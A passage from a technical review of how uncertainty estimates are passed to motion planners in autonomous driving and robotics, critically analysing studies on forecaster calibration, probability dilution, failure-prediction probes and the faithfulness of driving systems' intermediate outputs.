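$$E = \{\, y : (y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu) \le \beta \,\}, \qquad \beta = -2\ln(1-p)$$

contains the other vehicle's centre with probability $p$. The planner enlarges this ellipse by $\mathcal{R}$ and keeps the car's centre outside the result. No position inside the ellipse can then lead to a collision, so the chance of one is at most $1-p$. To check this quickly, the planner rescales space so that the ellipse becomes a circle, and the rule becomes

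$$\mathrm{dist}\left(\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),\ \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathcal{R}\right) \ge \sqrt{\beta}$$

With $p$ = 0.95, $\sqrt{\beta}$ is 2.45. If the forecast's sideways standard deviation is 0.5 m, the ellipse extends 1.22 m to each side. A car driving alongside must keep its centre 1.9 + 1.22 = 3.12 m from the predicted centre, which leaves a gap of 1.22 m between the two cars. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the gap.

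This is the smallest region that rules out a collision for every position in the ellipse. Shah and colleagues describe it as the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability, but a smaller region could still keep the risk below 5 percent. The guarantee applies to each vehicle separately, so with ten vehicles nearby the rule alone would allow a combined risk of up to 50 percent.

### The closed-loop scores

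The team tested the planner with forecasts reaching 3 and 8 seconds ahead. The table gives nuPlan's overall driving score, where higher is better, with standard errors. Progress is relative to the human driver's.

| Forecaster | Score, 3 s | Score, 8 s | Progress, 8 s | Time to collision, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.68 | 2.52 s |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.43 | 1.19 s |
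| Constant velocity | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.77 | 1.69 s |

HAICU leads Trajectron++ by 0.24 at 8 seconds, which is more than three standard errors if the results are independent. Its lead over Trajectron++ at 3 seconds is only 0.08 and its lead over constant velocity at 8 seconds is 0.07, each a little over one standard error. Only the first difference is clear from these figures, though a scenario-by-scenario comparison might separate the three forecasters better, since all were tested on the same scenarios.

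The forecasts also differ in time step, which is 0.3 seconds for the short horizon and 0.8 seconds for the long one. At 15 m/s, a car travels 12 m between the long-horizon planner's checks.

### Where HAICU's advantage came from

The nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so at run time HAICU received no information about how uncertain an object's class was, such as whether it was a pedestrian or a cyclist, and had none to pass to the planner. Its advantage must have come from what the network learned in training. The result is useful for training forecasters, but it does not test whether passing class uncertainty forward improves driving.

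Even the advantage from training may not be due to class probabilities. Shah and colleagues say the probabilities are the only difference between the two networks, but other design changes accounted for more than half of HAICU's original improvement over Trajectron++. Running the version of HAICU that receives only the top class through the same planner would have shown whether the probabilities were responsible.

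The team attributes the result to better calibration, but their own measurements only partly support this. On nuPlan, HAICU's calibration error, based on how often outcomes fell within the stated regions, was 0.19 at 3 seconds, slightly worse than Trajectron++'s 0.17. At 8 seconds, both scored 0.13. HAICU did better on negative log-likelihood, with 1.95 against 3.29 at 8 seconds.

HAICU's forecasts were also much narrower. The average entropy of its Gaussians at 8 seconds was 2.74, compared with 4.61 for Trajectron++. For a Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both directions, entropy is $\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, so these figures correspond to standard deviations of about 0.95 m and 2.4 m. A planner that avoids the 95 percent ellipse would have to stay about 2.3 m clear of other vehicles' predicted outlines with HAICU, and 5.9 m clear with Trajectron++. A car that has to stay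 almost 6 m from other vehicles will make little progress in traffic, which fits Trajectron++'s progress score of 0.43.

The constant-velocity forecaster's result fits poorly with the team's broader conclusion that the quality of the predicted distribution matters more for planning than the accuracy of its centre. The two learned forecasters do support that conclusion. HAICU produced better driving than Trajectron++, even though its average displacement error at 8 seconds, taking the best of five samples, was higher (5.70 m against 4.71 m). But constant velocity also scored well above Trajectron++, despite a very poor negative log-likelihood of 1,720. Its displacement error was the lowest of the three, at 3.87 m, and the team notes that traffic in many nuPlan scenarios moves at nearly constant speed. In such traffic, a narrow forecast in roughly the right place is often enough for planning.

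### Shrinking and stretching the uncertainty

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues multiplied every predicted covariance by a factor between 1/4 and 5 before passing it to the planner. HAICU scored highest, 0.77, with a factor of one third, compared with 0.73 unscaled and 0.64 with a factor of five. Cutting the covariance to a quarter raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 but reduced the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. The team concludes that HAICU's forecasts are too cautious.

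The excess caution may come from the planner's rule instead. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by one third has the same effect on the constraint as dividing $\beta$ by three, which turns a 95 percent ellipse into a 63 percent one. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between a forecaster that overstates its uncertainty and a rule that demands too much room, and this rule does demand more room than its nominal risk limit requires. The improvement from 0.73 to 0.77 is also about one standard error, and it is smaller than the unexplained difference between HAICU's unscaled score here and its 0.79 in the main comparison.

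Trajectron++ gained almost nothing from scaling its predicted uncertainty. It scored 0.56 unscaled, 0.58 with any of the three smaller factors, and 0.47 with a factor of five. Shah and colleagues call its behaviour erratic, which is true of progress and time to collision, but its overall score falls about as steadily as HAICU's. With a factor of one quarter, Trajectron++'s typical standard deviation would be 1.2 m if the test used the 8-second forecasts. That is not far above HAICU's unscaled 0.95 m, yet Trajectron++ still scored only 0.58 against HAICU's 0.73, so overly wide forecasts cannot fully explain its lower score.

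Shah and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ puts its ellipses in the wrong places. In one scene, the vehicle behind the car might turn right. HAICU predicted this turn with growing probability, while Trajectron++ missed it and the planner produced a jerky path. Their explanation is plausible and would explain why rescaling didn't help, but the evidence is one hand-picked scene from an open-loop test.

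### What better calibration buys

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, changed calibration more directly. They trained four existing pedestrian forecasters twice, once with the usual log-likelihood objective, which can reward overconfidence, and once with a new objective. For each forecast, the new objective computes the squared distance between the prediction and the true position, scaled by the predicted covariance:

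$$D^2 = (y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu)$$

If the forecasts are correct Gaussians, these values should follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The objective penalises the gap between this distribution and the observed one, as well as errors in the predicted mean.

A simulated robot then had to cross to a goal in 268 short scenarios from recorded pedestrian crowds. The new objective reduced calibration error in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered four forecasters on four sets of recordings. With it, the robot reached its goal more often in ten comparisons, equally often in one and less often in five.

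The size of the calibration gain mattered. In the nine comparisons where calibration error fell by more than 0.04, success rose in eight and stayed the same in the ninth. In the other seven, where calibration improved only slightly or got worse, success fell in five. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also observe that modest reductions in calibration error brought no noticeable benefit. These comparisons provide better evidence that calibration itself affects planning than Shah and colleagues' results do, because both forecasters in each pair had the same network. However, the 0.04 threshold is only a convenient way to divide the results, and many of the differences in success amount to a few scenarios.

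The safer robots were usually slower. In one set of street recordings, a forecaster's calibration error fell from 0.177 to 0.046 and collisions fell from 16 to 12 percent, but the average trip took 38 percent longer. The slowdown was greatest with the newest forecaster on the smallest set, where trips took twice as long and success rose from about 35 of 44 scenarios to 40. The forecaster's average displacement error almost tripled, from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, while its calibration error fell from 0.157 to 0.060. Its forecasts of where people would go were less accurate, but they reflected their own uncertainty better, so the robot took long detours.

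These planning tests used training and test data from the same places. When the researchers trained the newest forecaster on three locations and tested it on a fourth, its average calibration error with the new objective rose from 0.056 to 0.152. That was lower than the 0.196 from the usual objective under the same shift, but higher than the usual objective's error without the shift. The researchers did not run the planner on these forecasts.

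### Experiments that pass on live doubt

Some experiments pass uncertainty about the current scene to the planner. *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020) studied false detections, or "ghosts", in the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving network receives a grid showing the scene from above. The ordinary grid marks each detected object as present, while the "Soft BEV" grid marks it with the detector's confidence. The network learned by imitating an autopilot that knew the true scene and therefore drove through ghosts, so it could learn to discount objects detected with low confidence.

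| Input to the driving network | Average speed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| True objects only | 4.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ghosts, shown as real objects | 3.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ghosts, with a confidence cut-off | 4.0 m/s | 5% |
| Ghosts, shown with their confidence | 4.2 m/s | 5% |

Passing the confidence scores on restored the speed the car had lost to false detections. It did not make the car safer than the version that treated every false detection as real, which had no collisions. Compared with a cut-off like Autoware's, the soft grid gained 0.2 m/s at the same collision rate. When the researchers shifted the confidence scores away from those they had assumed, the cut-off version slowed to 3.9 m/s, while the soft grid version stayed at 4.2 m/s. In a further test with a real detection network on simulated laser data, the soft grid version collided in 5 percent of runs and the cut-off version in 10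 percent, but with a denser laser scanner both collided in 5 percent. The success rates that Bühler and colleagues report come in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests about 40 runs per setting, so 5 percent would be two collisions.

The soft version trained on scenes with ghosts, while the ordinary version trained only on clean scenes, so some of the benefit may have come from having seen ghosts before. A network trained on ghosts without confidence scores would have shown how much. Except in the laser tests, the confidence scores were also simulated, with true objects usually scoring higher than ghosts. That assumption fails for a real pedestrian in dark clothes who scores 0.31.

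In *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline in which every learned component represents its own uncertainty, close to what McAllister and colleagues had proposed. A simulated drone had to fly through a circuit of eight gates. The perception network compressed each camera image into ten numbers, and the researchers ran it 32 times with dropout sampling. They passed all 32 results to each of five control networks, which gave 160 proposed commands. For comparison, they kept the five control networks but used a perception network that represented the noise in its output but not epistemic uncertainty.

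The full pipeline passed an average of 19.77 gates, against 17.67 for the comparison. On tracks with more irregular gates, it passed 9.22 against 6.0. But its calibration error was higher, 0.0070 against 0.0013, because the control networks had not been trained on such widely scattered inputs. The best-calibrated of the five designs tested used a single control network and passed only 15.16 gates.

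The drone could not respond to uncertainty by slowing down or choosing another route, because the software averaged all the proposed commands and sent only the mean to the controller. The extra gates probably came from averaging over more varied estimates. Arnez and colleagues judged the differences to be small and ask whether the whole pipeline needs uncertainty estimates. They also found that the outputs split into two groups when the camera saw two gates. The pipeline had represented the choice correctly, but the final averaging could still send the drone between the gates.

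### Doubts that would change the plan

These experiments pass on all the uncertainty they have, whether or not it could affect the next action. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* uses a criterion it calls expected planning gain to decide which doubts deserve more computation. If $J_{\text{base}}$ is the cost of the best plan under a cautious reading of the scene, and $J(\xi)$ is the cost if a particular version $\xi$ of the scene is true, then

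$$\text{EPG} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac{J_{\text{base}} - J(\xi)}{J_{\text{base}}}\right]$$

Suppose a roadside barrier may extend into the lane, and the cautious plan goes around it at a cost of 5. In 80 percent of the sampled versions of the scene, the barrier is clear of the lane and the car could drive straight on at a cost of 1. In the other 20 percent, the detour is still necessary. The expected gain, as a fraction of the cautious plan's cost, is 0.8 × (5 − 1)/5 = 0.64.

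The system uses this number to decide when to query a large vision-language model in the cloud. It sends a query only if the expected gain exceeds the penalties for the query and the delay, and if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The cloud model then suggests a path, while the onboard planner keeps control.

In a CARLA test with seven familiar and four unfamiliar objects along a 110 m route, a car that queried the cloud selectively made two queries and finished in 22.4 seconds. A car that queried every five seconds made four queries and took 24.1 seconds, and a car without cloud help took 25.9 seconds. In slower runs, the selective car was two seconds faster than the periodic one when there were two unfamiliar objects, but slightly slower when there were one or none. The largest gain came at a crossroads where the selective car was following an unfamiliar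 vehicle. A well-timed query let it overtake and cut the trip from 23.4 to 17.3 seconds.

None of these comparisons tests the claim in the title. The researchers compared selective querying with no queries and with queries at fixed intervals. They left out the natural baseline, a car that asks for help whenever its perception is very uncertain. Selective querying clearly beats fixed-interval querying in busy scenes, but it is still unknown whether choosing when to query by expected planning gain works better than choosing by uncertainty alone.

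The method also depends on the perception system detecting its own uncertainty. The car flags an object as unfamiliar when the detector's confidence is below a cut-off, and this caught 61 percent of objects of new types. The sampled scenes vary the positions of detected obstacles, but none includes an obstacle that the detector missed.

### When more uncertainty makes a planner bolder

Understating uncertainty leads to plans that satisfy the safety rule when it is computed but violate it on the road. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) notes that the guarantee applies to the estimated distribution, which may differ from the true one. Inflating the uncertainty as a precaution reduces progress under an ellipse rule like Shah and colleagues', and can reduce safety under a rule that limits the computed probability of collision.

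In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain that, past a certain point, poorer tracking data lower the computed probability that two satellites will collide. This effect, called probability dilution, can also occur on the ground. For example, a robot's planned path might pass 2 m from a pedestrian's estimated position, with the same uncertainty in all directions. If the two touch when their centres come within 0.8 m, then past a certain point, more uncertainty lowers the computed probability of contact.

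| Standard deviation | Probability of contact | Distance a 95% ellipse rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5% | 2.0 m |
| 1.0 m | 5.0% | 3.2 m |
| 1.5 m | 5.8% | 4.5 m |
| 2.0 m | 4.8% | 5.7 m |
| 4.0 m | 1.7% | 10.6 m |

A planner with a 5 percent limit would reject this path at a standard deviation of 1.5 m and accept it at 2 m. The arithmetic is correct, because when the pedestrian could be almost anywhere, the chance of her being in any one small area is low. But if an engineer doubled a true standard deviation of 1.5 m to be safe, the computed risk would fall from 5.8 to 2.8 percent, and the planner would accept a path whose true risk exceeds its limit. Balch and colleagues show that keeping uncertainty ellipses from overlapping avoids the problem and caps the risk at the chosen level. However, the required distance then always grows with the uncertainty, until the robot can no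 longer move.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' planner has the same weakness. It approximates the probability of collision as the predicted density at the robot's position times a fixed area of about 0.5 m², and requires the result to be at most 20 percent. If the standard deviation of the pedestrian's predicted position exceeds about 0.63 m in both directions, the result is below 20 percent everywhere, even at the predicted position itself. The constraint then has no effect, and the robot is kept away from people by a fixed minimum distance and a penalty for approaching them.

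Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, show what may be dilution in closed-loop tests. A simulated robot had to travel 36 m along a corridor full of pedestrians, with uncertain estimates of both its own position and theirs. In the most crowded version, their planner reached the goal in 78 percent of runs, while an established planner that ignored uncertainty about the robot's own position managed 50 percent. They then deliberately made each kind of uncertainty too small or too large:

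| Pedestrian uncertainty | Robot-position uncertainty | Reached goal | Time | Predicted contact | Actual contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 47 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too small | Too large | 47% | 47 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 57 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 47 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

The contact columns give the average predicted risk and the share of time the robot spent within contact distance of someone. Overstating only the pedestrians' uncertainty made the robot slow but successful. Overstating the robot's position uncertainty as well made it faster again, halved the predicted risk and cut success from 95 to 67 percent. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The explanation fits, but they changed the position uncertainty by altering the noise settings of the robot's localisation software, which can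 also make the position estimate worse.

Other results make it less clear that accurate uncertainty is best. The robot succeeded in 88 percent of runs with both uncertainties set far too small and 78 percent with the default settings, so its lead over the established planner may not come from passing on position uncertainty. A run counted as a success even if the robot touched people on its way to the goal. In every row, the predicted risk was well below the actual contact rate, so even settings that overstated position uncertainty understated the risk of contact.

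A planner can also use a correct forecast in a way that makes it too cautious. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, point out that a plan's risk can be far below the limit set for the planner. They run several planners in parallel with different limits, estimate the risk of each resulting plan, and choose the least cautious acceptable one. This recovers some of the lost progress, but the risk estimates still depend on accurate forecasts.

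The value of passing uncertainty forward therefore depends mainly on what the planner can do with it. Bühler and colleagues' car could drive on past a detection that was probably false, and the cloud-assisted car could send a query whose answer might let it overtake. In both cases the uncertainty distinguished between situations that called for different actions. If a planner can respond only by keeping further away, better-calibrated uncertainty mostly trades speed for fewer collisions, as it did for Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' robot. That trade may be worthwhile on a crowded street, but a developer could get part of the benefit by making the vehicle drive more slowly, and none of these studies compared its planner with a slower one that ignored uncertainty.

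## Whether an end-to-end policy can tell when it is about to fail

An end-to-end policy does not pass uncertainty between modules, so a supervising driver or fallback system needs an overall signal that the policy may be about to fail. The signal is useful only if it rises early enough for the driver or fallback system to act before the failure. It must also rise in conditions unlike the training data, where the policy is more likely to be wrong and its uncertainty estimates are least reliable.

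### Disagreement among 128 plans

The most direct signal is the spread of trajectories that the policy could have produced. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured this spread while a policy drove in the CARLA simulator. Their system, EnDfuser, turns camera and laser data into 128 candidate trajectories for the next two seconds and follows one of them at random. It generates the candidates in parallel, so 128 take hardly longer than one. Its measure of uncertainty is the variance of the speeds the candidates imply. With an optional safety rule, the car brakes whenever this variance exceeds 0.4, a standard deviation of about 0.63 m/s.

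They tested the rule on two benchmarks. LAV uses two towns that the policy did not see in training. Longest6 uses the training towns, with denser traffic. The driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and running red lights.

| Benchmark | Safety rule | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | Off | 76.4 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
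| LAV | On | 78.1 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Longest6 | Off | 62.6 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6 | On | 61.9 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

Collisions fell on both benchmarks, but the score rose only on LAV, by 1.7 points. Each figure averages 27 evaluations with standard deviations of 4 to 6 points, so the gain on LAV is about 1.4 standard errors at best. EnDfuser also reached 78.1 on LAV without the rule when it used four denoising steps per trajectory instead of two.

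Unlike the planning studies, Wintel and colleagues compared the rule with lowering the car's speed by a fixed amount. The fixed reduction could raise the LAV score about as much as the rule did, but with more timeouts. They conclude that the rule tends to brake at dangerous moments, and their figures give this some support.

They also inspected the 100 moments of highest variance in one full evaluation on Longest6. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other traffic, and in the other 17 they could see no reason for the high variance. Seven included a collision, and nine more showed other unsafe behaviour. The benchmark has 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, so at the usual collision rate a full evaluation would contain about 55 vehicle collisions. The strongest spikes therefore probably coincided with only a small share of them. A lower threshold would catch more collisions, but the car would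 also brake more often. In one collision, the car changed lanes during a right turn and hit the vehicle beside it, with no spike in variance beforehand.

### Ranking whole runs

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, found a much stronger link between uncertainty and failure. They trained one network to drive every car in a simulated scene. In each training episode, half the cars earned an extra reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, which forced the other half to practise situations they handled badly. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network five times with dropout and added the disagreement among the action probabilities to the spread in the five estimates of how well the drive would go.

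The team sorted 113,000 drives on 10,000 held-out maps by uncertainty into ten equal groups. A drive failed if the car collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose from 1.01 percent in the least uncertain group to 14.96 percent in the most uncertain. The team also fitted a curve on training maps to convert uncertainty into a probability of failure. On the held-out maps, the expected calibration error of these probabilities was 0.014.

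The average calibration error of 1.4 percentage points is large for a policy that failed on at most about 3.6 percent of drives, the sum of its rates of collision, leaving the road and not finishing. A forecaster that gave every drive the same average risk could have had an error close to zero. The difference between the tenths is better evidence that the policy can tell when it is about to fail. If those average rates apply, the most uncertain tenth contained at least 40 percent of all failures, though 85 percent of the drives in it ended well.

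This policy took as input the road geometry and the exact positions, headings and speeds of nearby road users, rather than camera images or laser scans. Its inputs were therefore free of missed pedestrians and uncertainty about sensor data. The finding concerns learned planners, and a modular stack could use the same planner with the same uncertainty measure, so the result does not favour end-to-end driving. It also leaves open whether a policy that works from raw sensor data can detect its own mistakes.

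Marvi and colleagues assigned one uncertainty value to each whole drive, so the failure rates also do not show whether uncertainty peaked several seconds before a collision or just as the cars touched. The ranking is still useful to a developer choosing which recordings to study or train on, but a fallback system would need the time of the peak as well.

Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GroundControl*, also ranked whole runs, using 300 simulated tasks in which a vision-language model had to steer a robot to an object. They sorted the runs by different uncertainty signals and measured how many failures remained as they set aside the most uncertain runs. They then subtracted the result of a perfect ordering, so zero is the best possible score. With GPT-4o in control, the spread of actions scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for random numbers. Their own signal, which tracks the robot's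 distance from its goal over the whole run, scored 0.00. With GPT-5-mini, the spread of actions scored 0.03.

The "spread of actions" here is how evenly the robot used its eight possible movements during the run, not how confident the model was in any one movement. Its poor results with GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence about whether a policy's own uncertainty predicts failure.

The distance signal's near-perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because the signal comes close to measuring success itself. One of its components is the share of the original distance that the robot failed to cover, and a run counts as a success if the robot gets within 1 m of the object. A robot that starts 5 m away must therefore cover at least 80 percent of the distance to succeed. The researchers also calculated the signal after the run had ended. A version calculated during the run could still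 detect a robot going in circles, but it would need the distance to the goal, which a robot searching an unfamiliar home usually doesn't have.

### Looking for failure inside the network

Instead of measuring the policy's own doubt, developers can train a small second network to recognise the internal patterns that precede failures. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this for three end-to-end driving policies, which they left unchanged. Their probe reads the features that represent other road users, the car's own plan and the map, and gives each element a risk score $\ell_n$. It then combines the $N$ scores as

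$$g = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n}\right)$$

Suppose 49 elements score 0 and one pedestrian scores 6. The ordinary average is 0.12, but this formula gives 2.2, so the pedestrian still raises the overall score noticeably in a crowded scene.

The probe was trained to detect the two seconds before each of the policies' own failures in CARLA, which included collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. On DriveTransformer, one of the three policies, it scored a moment shortly before a failure higher than a random other moment 83 percent of the time. The figure was 72 percent for inconsistency between successive plans and controls, the best-known alternative signal in the comparison.

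The probe's advantage did not carry over to the share of failures flagged. With false alarms on 5 percent of the other frames, the probe warned of 49.7 percent of failures and the consistency signal warned of 50.5 percent. That false-alarm rate amounts to three seconds in every minute of uneventful driving. Liang and colleagues chose the threshold for this comparison on the test routes, so a deployed version could do worse.

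The average warning was 0.70 seconds counting missed failures as zero, or about 1.4 seconds for detected failures. At 15 m/s, a 1.4-second warning would come 21 m before a stationary obstacle. An automatic brake at 8 m/s² could stop the car in 14 m, but a supervising driver who took one second to react would have only 6 m left to brake.

A probe also cannot detect a danger that the policy has not yet represented. Jeon and colleagues found that predictions came late in near-collisions, which would limit how early a probe could give a warning.

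For robot arms, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, collected 3,180 runs by two VLAs and marked the moment when each failed run visibly went wrong or stopped making progress. Many earlier detectors were trained on every step of a failed run, including those after the mistake, so they may learn to recognise failures that have already happened, such as a cup lying on the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector only on the steps before the mistake. On unfamiliar tasks, this improved their measure of early detection by up to 30 percent over the strongest competing learned detector. Their detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

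Results from robot arms may not carry over to cars, because arms fail far more often. When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with a plan checker. If a detector catches 80 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of successful runs, 89 percent of its alarms are correct for a robot that fails at half its tasks, but fewer than 1 percent are correct for a car that fails on one trip in 1,000.

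### Unfamiliar stairs and unseen tasks

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, with test conditions close to those in training. Marvi and colleagues' held-out maps came from the same Waymo dataset as their training maps. They tested the policy's driving on two other datasets but did not check whether its uncertainty still predicted failure there. EnDfuser's LAV test used new towns, but the buildings, cars and weather came from the same simulator.

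In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged Spot robot climb staircases in real buildings. A network turned its laser scans into five waypoints, half a metre apart, each with a probability distribution. They trained the network on human demonstrations from 21 staircases and tested it on four others with seven to ten floors each. Its predicted uncertainty matched its errors on the training staircases, but on the new ones its errors were larger and its uncertainty did not increase enough to match.

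The failure was worst in a version that trained only on the original demonstrations, which needed eight human interventions on the four staircases. It placed high confidence in wrong waypoints, so a planner that gave less weight to uncertain waypoints could not keep it from hitting obstacles. A second version needed one intervention. It also trained on artificial scans from slightly different positions, paired with waypoints that led back to the demonstrated path.

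The researchers recalibrated the uncertainty using data from two of the new staircases and tested it on the other two. They aimed for regions that would contain the correct waypoint 90 percent of the time.

| Training and calibration data | Correct waypoint inside the region, robot driving itself |
|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 49–73% |
| With artificial viewpoints | 84–92% |

The ranges cover the five waypoints. Recalibrating on new staircases was not enough by itself, probably because the robot wandered into positions that the human demonstrators had avoided. This drift affects policies trained by imitation, and here it made both the waypoints and the uncertainty estimates wrong.

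The artificial viewpoints helped because the engineers anticipated what would change. They shifted the scanner by up to 20 cm sideways and turned it by up to 30 degrees, roughly as happens when a robot strays on a staircase. There is little reason to expect the same training to raise the robot's uncertainty appropriately in a stairwell full of smoke.

Podolinsky and colleagues measured how well a formal guarantee survives unfamiliar tasks. They choose an alarm threshold so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

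$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \text{early-detection rate} \ge \beta$$

The earlier detectors they list guarantee only the first condition, which a detector could meet by never raising an alarm. On familiar tasks, their own detector met both targets in every repetition where calibration had certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86 percent of such repetitions, compared with 0 to 21 percent for rival methods. That is a large improvement, but a safety case could not rest on a guarantee that may fail more than half the time. The guarantee depends on the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which is false for unfamiliar tasks.

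Other work on VLAs is more hopeful about detecting failure in unfamiliar conditions. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports that a linear probe could detect signs of imminent failure in OpenVLA even after changes in what its camera saw. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm when the network's features look unlike those from the training data, or when successive plans contradict each other. The feature test should respond to unfamiliar scenes by design, but the robot does not always fail in them.

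### What a warning can point to

A supervisor can learn from a single number that something is wrong, but not what. If an end-to-end policy's trajectories spread out near the pedestrian at the kerb, the cause could be the pedestrian, a gap in the oncoming traffic, or something no human can identify, as in 17 of the 100 EnDfuser scenes. A modular stack could report that an object at the kerb has a 41 percent chance of existing. A supervising driver would then know where to look, the car could slow down to get a better view, and an engineer would know which module to examine afterwards.

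Some jointly trained systems can give warnings of this kind too. *UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds uncertainty estimates to end-to-end systems that draw their own map of the road. The network predicts the position of every point on a road edge, lane divider or crossing, and how far off that position might be. The planner uses these estimates, and a final step rejects trajectories that run too close to an uncertain edge. An engineer can also use the estimates to see which edge was in doubt.

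In tests on recorded driving using an existing system called VAD, the method reduced collisions from 0.23 to 0.17 percent and conflicts with the edge of the drivable area from 1.39 to 0.80 percent. Estimating the map's uncertainty without the other changes reduced edge conflicts to 1.01 percent but raised collisions slightly, to 0.25 percent. The final selection step reduced edge conflicts from 1.06 to 0.80 percent, but the version without it checked only for other road users, so part of the gain may come simply from checking the road edges.

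The selection step can also suffer from the dilution that affects some collision limits. It treats a trajectory as risky if its negative log-likelihood under the predicted edge position is low. In one dimension, for an edge at distance $d$ with uncertainty $b$, this is

$$\ln(2b) + \frac{d}{b}$$

For an edge 1 m away, the value falls from 4.1 to 1.7 as $b$ grows from 0.2 m to 1 m, so the path correctly looks riskier. But the value rises to 2.5 when $b$ is 5 m, so a very uncertain edge can look safer than a moderately uncertain one.

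*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports high expected calibration errors in existing end-to-end systems. In its example, a car plans a path off the road, through an area that its own map confidently but wrongly marks as drivable. Being able to read that map would do little to help a supervisor catch the error.

Their camera-based system instead estimates, for every pixel of an overhead map, the probability $p$ that the car can drive there. It allows for sensor noise and occlusion, then calculates a safety score

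$$S = p(1-H) + 0.5H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the drivable-or-not question in bits. Each trajectory gets the lowest score along its path. On difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, adding uncertainty raised the overall driving score from 66.55 to 69.19. Adding the map without uncertainty had already raised it from 59.70 to 66.55, so most of the benefit came from the map.

The formula moves the scores of uncertain pixels towards 0.5 from both directions. A pixel with a 30 percent chance of being drivable scores 0.48, so uncertainty raises its score, although a separate rule discards paths through pixels the system classes as non-drivable. The benchmark's traffic doesn't react to the car. The method also estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, so it may flag a road edge blurred by rain, but it isn't designed to flag a kind of road that was missing from its training data.

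Failure detectors are also becoming more specific. Liang and colleagues' probe can give separate scores for other road users, the car's plan and the map, though its alarm uses only the combined score. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector sorts failures into ten types, such as a bad grasp or no progress. On unseen tasks, the correct type was among its top three up to 44 percent more often than with a baseline that relied on the most common types. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vision-language model using examples they made by altering successful runs. The model detects failed robot actions and describes step by step what went wrong. Adding it to an existing robot policy increased the policy's success rate.

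All these labels come from lists or examples that developers prepared in advance, much like the fields of a modular interface. A module-level warning is usually more precise about the source of the doubt, but it cannot give an uncertainty estimate for a pedestrian the detector missed, and it doesn't indicate whether the doubt matters to the plan. A probe trained on failures is at least meant to detect doubt that matters to the plan.

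Uncertainty estimates might not have prevented EnDfuser's lane-change collision in either an end-to-end policy or a modular stack. The policy's speed variance gave no sign of trouble, and a module that had detected the neighbouring vehicle with full confidence would have passed on no uncertainty. An independent checker that compared the planned path with the neighbouring vehicle's position could have rejected the manoeuvre even if both systems' uncertainty estimates were low.

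## Whether visible intermediate outputs and stated reasons explain the action

Engineers fixing a driving policy and investigators studying a crash need to know why the policy proposed an action, although a checker can reject a dangerous plan without this information. Many driving systems appear to explain their actions by showing boxes around road users, a map of the drivable space, or a written reason such as "slow down for the red light". An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the action. A merely plausible explanation can fit the scene and the manoeuvre without having influenced the car.

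### Which outputs the planner reads

Let $h$ be the features a network computes from its sensors, $z$ an output that people can read, and $a$ the plan. A strict modular stack and a jointly trained network with a display produce the plan differently:

$$\text{modular: } a = f(z) \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } z = g(h), \quad a = f(h)$$

In the modular stack, the planner receives only the outputs passed through the interface, so those outputs help determine the plan. An engineer can delete a pedestrian's bounding box from the log, rerun the planner and see exactly how the box affected the plan. In the joint network, deleting the box does not change the plan, because the planner takes the network's internal features as input rather than the box.

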